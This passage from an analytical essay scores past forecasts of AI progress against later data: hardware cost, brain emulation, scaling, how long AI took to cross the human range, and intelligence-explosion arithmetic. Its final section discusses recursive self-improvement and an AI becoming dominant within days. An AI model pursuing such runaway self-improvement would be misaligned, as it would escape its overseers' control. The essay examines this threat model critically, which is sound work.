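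Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card for video games, makes a convenient test because it went on sale in January 2025 at $999. It performs 56 trillion calculations per second in 32-bit arithmetic, the standard format for such cards. In 2015 the same company's GTX 970 offered about 12 trillion per $1,000, so Urban had the starting point about right. But from his 10 trillion, the figure rose less than sixfold in ten years, when he needed a thousandfold. That is a doubling every four years, which would put the $1,000 brain in 2055. (Adjusting for inflation would help him slightly.)

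The card is far faster with less precise numbers. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5080* advertises 1,801 trillion operations per second, which assumes 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips half the sums when enough of the numbers are zero. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* lists the larger RTX 5090 at 105 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers and 3,352 trillion with 4-bit numbers. The format alone makes a 32-fold difference, far more than ten years of better chips did.

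Using the 4-bit figure seems fair, since neural networks can run well on low-precision numbers and the brain's parts are imprecise too. In 2015 Tom Bartol and colleagues at the Salk Institute estimated that synapses, the connections between neurons, come in about 26 distinguishable sizes in a rat's hippocampus, which is less than five bits of information. Even at 4 bits, matching Urban's estimate for the brain would take between five and six of these cards.

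The estimate for the brain is much less certain than the one for the chip. In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec scaled up an estimate for the retina and got about $10^{14}$ calculations per second for the whole brain. Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed several methods in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, thought $10^{15}$ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a fairly simple simulation of every neuron and synapse would take $10^{18}$. The table gives the number of RTX 5080 cards needed to match one brain under each estimate.

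| Number format | Trillion calculations per second | Moravec ($10^{14}$) | Carlsmith ($10^{15}$) | Urban ($10^{16}$) | Sandberg and Bostrom ($10^{18}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.88 | 114 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 32-bit | 56 | 1.8 | 18 | 178 | 18,000 |
| 16-bit | 225 | 0.4 | 4.4 | 44 | 4,400 |
| 4-bit, skipping zeros | 1,801 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 560 |

Urban's projection failed in every number format under his own estimate of the brain's computing power, but it came true on time under Carlsmith's estimate with 4-bit arithmetic. Even without the 64-bit row, the results differ by a factor of about 300,000, so the method could not have supported a forecast as precise as a single year.

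Calculations per second also leave out memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and storing each in 4 bits would take 50 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes of memory, so one brain would fill about 3,000 cards.

Computing power per dollar has fallen since the card's launch, because AI companies have bought so much memory that graphics cards cost more each season. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5090 and 5080 Founders Edition GPUs* (2026) reports that most RTX 5080s were priced at least 45% above list early in the year. PCGamesN's *Nvidia RTX 50 graphics cards see drastic rises above retail price* (2026) gives a median August price of $900 for the RTX 5070, which launched at $549. At the August price, $1,000 buys about 34 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, down from 56 trillion at the start of 2025. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that card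 prices rose another 35% in the three months to early November.

### The fastest computer of 2026

Alexander's hardware projection is easier to score. His *Superintelligence FAQ* said the top supercomputer of 2016 was a hundred times as fast as that of 2006, and projected another hundredfold gain by 2026 if progress continued. TOP500, the standard ranking, comes out twice a year and measures how fast each machine solves a very large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The 2006 figure comes from TOP500's *November 2006* (2006), the 2016 figure from its *Highlights* (2016), and the latest from its *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). One petaflop/s is a quadrillion calculations per second.

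| List | Fastest machine | Speed (petaflop/s) | Gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2006 | BlueGene/L, United States | 0.28 | |
| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight, China | 93 | 331-fold |
| November 2026 | LineShine, China | 2,198 | 24-fold |

The trend did not continue, and the projection was about four times too high. Alexander had also understated the earlier growth by a factor of three. If he had extended the true figure, his projection would have been 14 times too high.

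Growth slowed partly because new hardware was going to AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives this as the reason the November list had only 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. Epoch AI tracks 96 of these data centres, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites its figure for the two largest, which together have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. One H100 performs about a quadrillion 16-bit calculations per second, so the two sites average around $10^{21}$ each, or 100,000 brains on Urban's estimate. Even after a generous discount for the coarser arithmetic, that is several hundred times the speed of TaihuLight. Alexander's hundredfold projection was too high for the machines on the list, but those that train AI exceeded it.

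He wanted the figure for an argument about speed. AlphaGo, the program that beat Lee Sedol, used about half a petaflop/s. If an AI as clever as Einstein ran on similar hardware and had one great idea every five years, it would have one a week on TaihuLight. It would have one every two hours or so on the computer he projected for 2026, and about every ten hours on LineShine, so the shortfall barely affects his point.

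His assumption that a much bigger computer would be available matters more. AlphaGo needed only a small fraction of the world's best hardware, so it could have been moved to a much larger machine. The companies behind today's strongest models already train them on some of the world's largest computers. They can run many copies of a finished model at once, but no one has a machine two hundred times larger to move it to.

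Kurzweil also made a projection for the whole world, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs from his book. He expected that by the early 2030s people would add at least $10^{26}$ calculations per second of new computing power every year, which he took to equal all living human brains combined. The 96 sites have the power of 15.8 million H100s, or about $1.6\times10^{22}$ calculations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the sites' total kept growing at that rate, it would reach $10^{26}$ in about 2036, a few years late. But somebody would have to pay for more than six thousand times as much computing power as those sites have today.

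### Worms, brains and nanobots

To show how quickly brain science might move, Urban wrote that scientists had just emulated the brain of a one-millimetre flatworm with 302 neurons (actually the roundworm *C. elegans*). He added that an ant might follow before too long, and then a mouse. Muehlhauser's full reply was "No we haven't." Scientists had not emulated the worm's brain when Urban wrote, so he had no first success from which to extrapolate to ants and mice.

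Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the worm in 1986. It shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out most of how each neuron responds to signals, which an emulation also needs. One of the most detailed simulations of the worm, published by a Chinese team in 2024, modelled 136 of its 302 neurons.

Brain mapping has advanced faster than brain emulation. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and fills more than a million cubic millimetres.

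Urban cited "optimistic estimates" that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by 2030. Kurzweil similarly expected complete maps of its computationally relevant features by the third decade of this century. He pointed to the Human Genome Project, which had looked hopeless at 1980s sequencing speeds but finished on time because sequencing capacity doubled every year. According to AI Impacts, he believed brain scanning was improving in the same way, with resolution and data volume both doubling annually.

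Whole-brain maps have not kept that pace. They grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 139,000 in 2024, which is one doubling every 4.3 years. Mapping a human brain would require 19 more doublings, which would take until about 2043 at one a year and past 2100 at the historical rate. Two maps are too few to establish a reliable trend, and AI has sped up the tracing of neurons through the images, but even the faster rate misses 2030 by about 13 years. Muehlhauser suspected that "approximately zero neuroscientists" believed the 2030 date. He also expected limits in scanning and knowledge of neurons to hold emulation back long after computers were fast enough, and so far they have.

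In his second part, Urban reported that Kurzweil expected advanced nanotechnology by the 2020s. Muehlhauser found that the footnote for this claim led to a page about something else. He also doubted that any nanotechnologist would agree with the date if Urban meant the kind described by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which tiny machines assemble objects atom by atom. Kurzweil himself was more cautious in his 2008 article, at least about medical robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries. He put those "a couple of decades away at least", which means 2028 or later.

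Three years of the 2020s remain, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Chemists have made much simpler devices. In 2018 a team in China and the United States injected mice with folded sheets of DNA that opened at a tumour and released a clotting agent to cut off its blood supply. Each of these devices does one thing and cannot build anything.

### Copying, breeding or self-improvement

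Fast hardware would still need the right software, and Urban described three ways to get it. The first was to copy the brain, either by borrowing its methods or by scanning a real one and running it on a computer. The second was to imitate evolution by combining the code of the most successful programs and discarding the rest. The third was to rely on recursive self-improvement from the start, which Urban thought might be the most promising method.

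Developers took none of these routes to the models of 2026, although Urban described the right technology. As an example of borrowing from the brain, he mentioned the artificial neural network, which begins by guessing at random and strengthens the connections that lead to right answers. Muehlhauser correctly noted that such networks went back to the 1940s, and objected that they mimicked the brain only in the most basic sense. He also thought they were probably a poor example of the insights that human-level AI would need, but nearly all the progress since has come from making them bigger and training them for longer.

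A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, a method called backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the network's error. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error and repeats this on the next batch of examples. Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of a text, and developers later also reward them for completing tasks.

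Evolving programs through simulated selection is much slower than training a network with backpropagation, because each trial shows only how well one candidate did, while backpropagation gives a direction for every weight at once. Simulated evolution is still used in a small role. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program and the system keeps the best versions. One of its discoveries cut the training time of Google's models by 1%.

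Brain science contributed little to the design either. Most language models use the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Its great advantage was practical, since it handles all the words of a passage in parallel during training, which suits graphics chips. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, showed how dependably such models improve with size. They found that a model's prediction error $L$ falls with the computing power $C$ used to train it, roughly as

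$$L\propto C^{-0.05}$$

as long as the model and its training data grow too. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%. That looks like a poor bargain, but it held across many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what it would get for its money before spending it.

Urban also wrote that most current models of how to reach human-level AI involved AI improving itself. Muehlhauser questioned this ("They do? Says who?") and expected human engineers to do most of the work until shortly before the goal. That describes the following decade well. People designed the networks, gathered the data and ran the experiments, and AI began to do a large share of the research only when it was already very capable.

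### Bigger budgets

Kurzweil assumed a fixed budget of $1,000 and steadily improving chips. In practice, budgets grew much faster than chips improved. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ben Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would account for more than half of that growth. The rest came from better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer training runs.

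Algorithms also improved. In 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. The table compares these rates with the two trends that Urban and Alexander relied on.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Over ten years at that rate |
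|---|---|---|
| 32-bit computing per $1,000, 2015 to 2025 | 1.2-fold | 6-fold |
| Fastest machine on the TOP500, 2016 to 2026 | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |
| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4-fold | 6,000-fold |
| Performance from the same computing power, through better algorithms | 2.8-fold | 33,000-fold |
| Computing power used in training | 4- to 5-fold | 1 million- to 10 million-fold |

The hardware argument may have been right for the wrong reason. Kurzweil thought hardware had to be ready when brain science delivered the software. AI Impacts noted that Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing fast but never compared its pace with that of hardware, so his argument didn't show that the two would be ready together. They weren't, but this mattered less than expected because developers could use computing power to produce software through training. A developer who could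 not write down how to translate a poem or find a bug could pay for a long enough training run and get a network that did both.

Muehlhauser came closer to this than Urban or Kurzweil did. He pointed out that human-level AI might need less computing power than the brain, and that the more computing power was available, "the dumber (less efficient)" a design could be. Large language models fit that description. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears and reads by age twenty.

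This makes the total amount of calculation in a training run a better guide than calculations per second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2\times10^{25}$ calculations to train GPT-4. A single RTX 5080 at its full 16-bit speed would need about 3,000 years to do that many. On Urban's estimate, a brain performs $10^{25}$ calculations in its first thirty years, so training GPT-4 took about as much calculation as two brains do in that time. With Moravec's figure for the brain, the equivalent is two hundred brains, so the comparison does not clearly vindicate Kurzweil.

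The $1,000 mark turned out to be irrelevant. Urban wrote that once $1,000 bought a brain's worth of calculation, AGI could become "a very real part of life". ChatGPT reached the public in November 2022, when $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of that in 32-bit arithmetic. Its users shared OpenAI's hardware, so they didn't need to own it.

Kurzweil's general expectation that growing computing power would bring very capable AI in the 2020s has proved much more accurate than his account of how this would happen. Chips got cheaper more slowly than he expected and brain science supplied almost none of the software, but higher spending and better algorithms more than made up for both. Chips could in principle keep getting cheaper for decades, but spending has a limit. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. At the same rate of growth,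 a single run would cost a trillion dollars by about 2035.

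## Did AI pass through the human range in a moment?

Bigger budgets and better algorithms give no obvious reason for AI progress to speed up at human-level ability. The essays predicted that AI would quickly surpass people anyway, partly because they placed a dull adult and Albert Einstein close together on the scale of possible minds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued for years that AI would pass through the human range in a moment. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he drew two lines. The first showed how intelligence looks in everyday life, and ran from "village idiot" to "Einstein". On the second, a mouse, a chimp, the idiot and Einstein all sat near the left end, and the line continued far to the right. He reasoned that the idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts and differ by minor tweaks at most, while a chimp's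 brain differs much more from both. When he showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein belonged far to the right.

In Wait But Why, Urban drew intelligence as a staircase with all of humanity on one step. A machine two steps higher would exceed us by as much as we exceed chimps. He thought a machine might need years to climb one step from the chimp's level, but perhaps only hours per step once it was two above ours. His argument for a quick crossing combined the narrowness of the human range with a machine's ability to improve itself. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quotes the passage that brings the two together, in which an AI at the village idiot's level improves itself once and is perhaps already at Einstein's.

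Alexander's two scales separate these reasons, because AI gains a steady two points a year on both. AI takes 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein on the first scale and five years on the second. The human range's share of the time from rat to Einstein can be compared with real cases. It is 70 of 100 years (70%) on the first scale and 5 of 35 years (14%) on the second.

### Evolution and computer Go

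Alexander defended the second scale with evolutionary time, but his numbers don't follow from it. He allowed fifty million years and 30 points for the step from rat to chimp. At that rate, the five million years from chimp to human would be worth 3 points, and the average person would score 63 rather than the 98 he assigned. He presumably thought, reasonably, that people are far cleverer than chimps. If so, evolution made a very large change in a short time, and the time it took is a poor guide to the size of a mental difference.

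He also argued that the gap between an average person and Einstein must be small because it is only random variation. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why that doesn't follow. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability even if a better brain were very hard to design. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't make the working machine easy to build. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same layout as anyone else's, yet an engineer who had matched it would still be far from matching a working brain. Runners also have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre one.

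His example of computer Go has a different problem, which is his choice of start and end points. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Go programs go from "dumber than children" in 1997 to the best in the world in 2016. But the children who played for that prize were strong young amateurs, and a program that can beat one with an eleven-stone start is already much better than a beginner. The final six months before the win over Lee Sedol also look less sudden if we count the head start that programs needed against professionals. MoGo beat a professional with nine extra stones in 2008, and Zen did it with four in 2012. AlphaGo needed none in October 2015, which was a real leap but covered only the top of the human range.

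Alexander noticed much of this himself within a year. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), a post on Slate Star Codex, he quoted his own Go passage and compared it with data Katja Grace had collected, which showed programs improving gradually for decades. He found her evidence "overall very convincing" and considered several explanations. The one he thought fitted best puts a mouse at 10, a chimp at 20, the village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. This is close to the scale he had rejected in the FAQ as biased.

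He didn't find this entirely comforting. If people are that far above chimps, evolution produced an enormous gain in a few million years, largely by enlarging a brain that already worked. A wide human range would take AI longer to cross, but engineers might be able to produce a similar gain just by adding hardware.

### From beginner to best in the world

Chess has the longest record. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) finds that programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human players. It uses Elo ratings, which measure players by their results against each other. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating ever is 2882. The first complete chess program played at roughly beginner level in 1957, though the sources for that date are poor. Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, reached master level in 1983.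 Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player. AI Impacts therefore uses 2006 as the end date, when a program called Rybka was rated 2902.

Programs gained about 43 points a year over that period. From 2006 to 2020 the best rating rose by about 47 points a year, to 3558. Machines earn these ratings mostly against other machines, so the comparison with people is rough. Progress neither stalled nor sped up sharply at the human level. Programs of this kind search through possible moves, and looking one move further ahead multiplies the computation required, so exponentially faster chips produced fairly steady improvement in play.

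AI took more than thirty years to cross the human range in Go. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. She puts the end of the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and a newer version beat that one in 89 of 100 games. Draughts programs took about forty years to go from respectable amateur to world class. For the video game StarCraft, AI Impacts gives about twenty years from beginner to high professional level.

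AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. The standard test, ImageNet, gave a program five guesses at what was in a photograph. In a trial for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people had a median error rate of 19%. The neural network AlexNet beat that in 2012 with 15.3%. The better of two people who had studied the categories had an error rate of 5.1%, and a much deeper network reached 4.5% in 2015. AI therefore went from novice to trained-expert level in three years, after at least fourteen years below novice level. But nobody competes seriously at labelling photographs, so we don't know how well the best person in the world would do.

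Language models also improved quickly, at least on written tests. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. People hired online got 34.5% right, and the researchers estimated that experts would get about 90%. That estimate assumes a specialist in every subject, so probably no single person could reach it. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 32% with extra training. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and OpenAI's o1 passed 90% in 2024. Individual releases could look like Urban's sudden jump. Skeptic magazine reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored at the 25th percentile on the mathematics part of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. GPT-4, released less than four months after ChatGPT, scored at the 80th.

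A second test by Hendrycks and colleagues, called MATH, uses problems from school competitions and comes closer to measuring the distance from ordinary to brilliant. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. GPT-2 got 7%. Google's Minerva passed the student in June 2022, and o1 passed the medallist in September 2024. By the end of 2025 models were also matching the best entrants in the Putnam. Progress was much faster than most people in the field had expected. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* quotes an OpenAI researcher who in 2021 had forecast a score of 30% on MATH for July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

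| Task | First program | Beginner or ordinary level | Expert level | Level of the best people | Share of the time spent in the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1957 | 1983 | 2006 | Nearly all |
| Go | 1968 | By 1987 | About 2012 | 2017 | At least 61% |
| Labelling photographs | By 1998 | 2012 | 2015 | Unknown | At most 18% |
| Competition mathematics, by language models | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 50% |

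Chess fits Alexander's first scale, or an even more stretched-out one, and image recognition fits his second. In mathematics, AI went from the student's level to the best people's in three years. That is only 4% of the time since 1956, when the first theorem-proving program ran, though the percentage depends on the starting date chosen. None of these crossings took hours or days, but the three years in mathematics are close to the five in Alexander's second example.

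A single program can cross the human range much faster than its field does. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random chess moves and overtook the best existing program after four hours of playing against itself, which fits the rapid crossing Urban described. But it ran on thousands of specialised chips and used methods that researchers had spent decades developing.

### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

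The fastest recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. A player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. When the foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Scores on an earlier version, ARC-AGI-2, rose more slowly, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra eighteen months later.

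The 100% came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The same model can therefore appear to match people or fall well short of them depending on the software around it, so it is hard to say when AI reached human level even on one narrow test. People can already solve these puzzles, so the scores mostly measure AI's progress towards human ability and can't show how long AI would take to get from an average person's level to a genius's.

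### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021 Yudkowsky debated the speed of AI progress with Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who expected progress to be much smoother. They looked for a forecast they disagreed on and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

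In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) puts that at the 92nd percentile of the contestants and notes that prediction markets had thought a gold unlikely that year. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano had also given only a 4% chance to AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and none did. (Google's system solved the sixth problem in 2024, but his rule for choosing the hardest picked the third that year.)

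Yudkowsky's win is worth very little as evidence about who understands AI better. Forecasters often measure such evidence in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in someone's favour:

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\text{ bit for Yudkowsky},\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13\text{ bits for Christiano if no AI had won gold}$$

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected the opposite of what happened. Their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85 respectively, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. A reader who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, though Christiano thought even that might be too big a change because neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

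The forecast was also only loosely connected to their real disagreement. Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he expected smooth progress mainly in fields where many people were already investing, and few had invested in machines that prove theorems. That year's contest was also a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems the systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50, a level only two other problems had reached since 2000. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI concluded that the golds showed greater reliability but no clear new ability, since no problem fell in the wide gap between "medium" and "brutal".

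AFP reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu scored 100% on the 2026 Olympiad. Google's specialised system had earned a silver in 2024, so AI took two years to get from silver to a perfect score.

### Which crossing?

In 2017 Alexander wondered whether machines stay in the human range for so long because they are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. His example was self-driving cars, which reacted faster than any driver and never got lost but could mishandle ice or an animal on the road. He still found it strange that machines' average performance so often fell between that of the worst human and the best. One of his readers offered a good explanation: people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance. Nobody records how long computers took to get from a poor clerk's arithmetic to a prodigy's, because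 they passed both straight away. The measured crossings are therefore a biased sample in which slow ones are probably over-represented.

This unevenness matters more for AI as a whole. Suppose, using Alexander's first scale, that a model scores 250 at mathematics and 20 at household repairs. If mathematics gets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and repairs get the rest, its overall score is

$$250w+20(1-w)=20+230w$$

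With a weight below about 17%, the model scores lower than the village idiot's 60. With a weight above about 78%, the same model scores higher than Einstein's 200, and nothing about it determines which weight is right. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, describes a similar oddity in the usual scale. A narrow program ranks below people even when it beats them all at its one task, because the ranking also depends on how many things a mind can do.

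Even the spacing between animals depends on whether it is measured by ratio or by subtraction. Biologists compare brain sizes, adjusted for body size, using the encephalization quotient, which Alexander gives as 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimp is larger than the step from chimp to human by ratio (five times against three) but smaller by subtraction (2 points against 5). The essays drew their lines and staircases without specifying which measure the spacing represented.

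AI has entered and left the human range at different times for different skills. It passed the top of the range in arithmetic in the 1940s, in chess in 2006, and in competition mathematics around 2025. It is still within the range for most office work and has barely entered it for household repairs. Measured from the first skill to the last, the crossing has already taken more than eighty years, but choosing a narrower set of skills could give almost any length.

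### How defenders reply

Some defenders say that Yudkowsky's diagram was only about how much room there is above Einstein, and made no claim about time. The 2008 essay supports them, since it contains no dates, but Yudkowsky himself declined this defence. In 2025 he agreed that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. But he thought AI had arguably reached the idiot's level only with OpenAI's 2024 models, and he pointed out that the period in question was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history.

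By that reckoning the crossing has been quick, with about two years between those models and the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. It is still far slower than people in this circle used to describe. In 2015 Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and had proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February.

Another defence is that language models are a poor test of the claim. They learn by imitating human writing, which carries them quickly to a roughly human level and gives them less to copy beyond it. They also know far more than any person, which can hide how poorly they reason about anything new. A person improves much more over a thousand games of chess than a program learning from scratch does. On this view, a machine that learned as efficiently as people might still go from idiot to Einstein in days. That is possible,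 but METR's measurements show that the length of task models can complete has grown faster in recent years, which counts against the idea that imitation has been holding AI back near the human level. The defence also excludes every AI built so far, so no evidence from the past decade could count against it.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* makes the more testable argument that small differences in ability matter enormously near the top. Someone slightly better than everyone else at seeing deep connections might solve in a year a problem that would otherwise take the whole field decades. If that's right, AI could improve at a steady rate and still seem to change suddenly, because its results would be unremarkable until it passed the best specialists. Chess ratings can't show this effect because they only record who wins, but mathematics might. Programs had helped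 with calculation and checking for half a century, and then within about two years language models went from failing most Olympiad problems to helping settle questions that the best mathematicians had left open.

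## Would AI that improves AI become superintelligent within hours or days?

AI took years to cross the human range in chess, Go and mathematics, but people did most of the research that got it there. Urban and Alexander expected the biggest jump to come later, when AI took over the research. In the post that Gizmodo Australia reprinted, Urban describes a machine that takes decades to reach a low level of general intelligence, then goes from a four-year-old's understanding to superintelligence in two and a half hours.

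Urban argued from a machine's physical advantages and never calculated those two and a half hours. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of 2015 ran at two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A machine could also enlarge its memory, edit its own code and share what one copy learned with all the others. But billions of neurons work at once, so the ratio of neuron to processor speed is a poor guide to speed of thought. Processors still run at a few billion cycles a second, and a language model writes perhaps a hundred times as fast as a person types.

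### Ninety days of breakthroughs

Alexander did show his working. In the *Superintelligence FAQ* he imagines an AI as clever as Einstein that studies AI and rewrites itself after every discovery. It starts on 1 January and makes its first breakthrough after nine days. Each later gap is 10% shorter than the one before, so the next breakthroughs come on about 18 and 25 January. The gaps add up to a finite number:

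$$9+9(0.9)+9(0.9)^2+\dots=\frac{9}{1-0.9}=\frac{9}{0.1}=90\text{ days}$$

Infinitely many breakthroughs would therefore fit in before the end of March. At every breakthrough, the wait for the next one is a tenth of the time remaining, so it is about three days at the start of March and one second when ten seconds are left. Alexander put that last stage late on 29 March, a day or two early. (He describes the gain as a "10% speed improvement". Taken literally, that divides each gap by 1.1 and gives 99 days, but his dates fit gaps that shrink by 10%.)

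He calls this loop exponential, but it grows faster than that, because the AI's speed reaches infinity on a particular date, which never happens on an exponential curve. After only about 129 breakthroughs, the AI is making one a second and working nearly 800,000 times as fast as on New Year's Day.

The result depends on an assumption that Alexander didn't state, which is that the hundredth breakthrough takes no more work than the first. Researchers usually find the easy improvements early. Suppose each breakthrough makes the AI 10% faster, but the next one needs 12% more work. Then every gap is longer than the last:

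$$\frac{1.12}{1.10}\approx 1.018$$

The intelligence explosion no longer happens. The AI keeps getting faster, but it makes 30 breakthroughs in its first year and only 20 in its second. The table shows how much the extra work matters if each breakthrough adds 10% to the AI's speed.

| Extra work for each new breakthrough | Each gap, compared with the last | Time for 129 breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
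| None | 9% shorter | 99 days |
| 8% | 1.8% shorter | 449 days |
| 10% | The same | 3.2 years |
| 12% | 1.8% longer | 12.5 years |

At 8%, an intelligence explosion still happens, after 495 days, but at 12% it doesn't. Nobody can measure the difficulty of future research nearly well enough to tell those two numbers apart. In Bostrom's terms, the question is whether recalcitrance rises faster than optimization power.

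Alexander expected readers to object that he was extrapolating a trend too far. He replied that the world economy had taken a thousand years to double after 1 AD, then five hundred, then three hundred, and that it now doubled every ten. The ten-year figure is roughly right only if output isn't adjusted for inflation. Real output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. The growth in his example sped up for centuries but stopped speeding up after 1950–1973, when it was fastest, at nearly 5% a year.

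In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of the same shape as Alexander's to world population, and the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked within the decade, and the population on that date was about 8.3 billion. Alexander claimed only that a runaway loop was one more possibility to worry about.

### Waiting for results

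Muehlhauser objected to Urban's scene for a different reason. He wrote that a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, and that a learner sometimes has to wait for a slow natural process to finish. Even a one-second test is slow for a machine that thinks this fast. A machine could run 5,400 such tests in a row during the last ninety minutes of Urban's scene, but the experiments that matter in AI research take far longer. Training a leading model takes weeks or months.

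This objection also rules out an explosion in Alexander's arithmetic, even if breakthroughs never get harder. Suppose the AI must spend one day testing each change, however fast it thinks. The 129 breakthroughs still require 90 days of thinking, but with testing they take 219 days, and the AI never makes more than one a day. Testing many ideas at once would help only partly, because a good second experiment often depends on the result of the first.

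Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher on AI risk, replied to a broader form of this objection. The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence had argued that uncertainty grows so quickly the further ahead one predicts that more computing power soon stops helping. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepted that such limits exist but saw no reason to think people were close to them. He cited a forecasting contest on world politics in which the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days away. Most of these top forecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects but got more out of the same public information.

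Sotala concluded that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks, because nobody had found a meaningful lower limit on the time required. That was fair, but it only described what people couldn't rule out, and he attached no probability to it. His account of expertise also supports Muehlhauser. He wrote that people become skilled when they get quick and clear feedback, which is why weather forecasters are good at their jobs and intelligence analysts often aren't. An AI that improves AI gets clear feedback from a benchmark score, but it may have to wait for a long training run to finish first.

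### Christiano's slow takeoff

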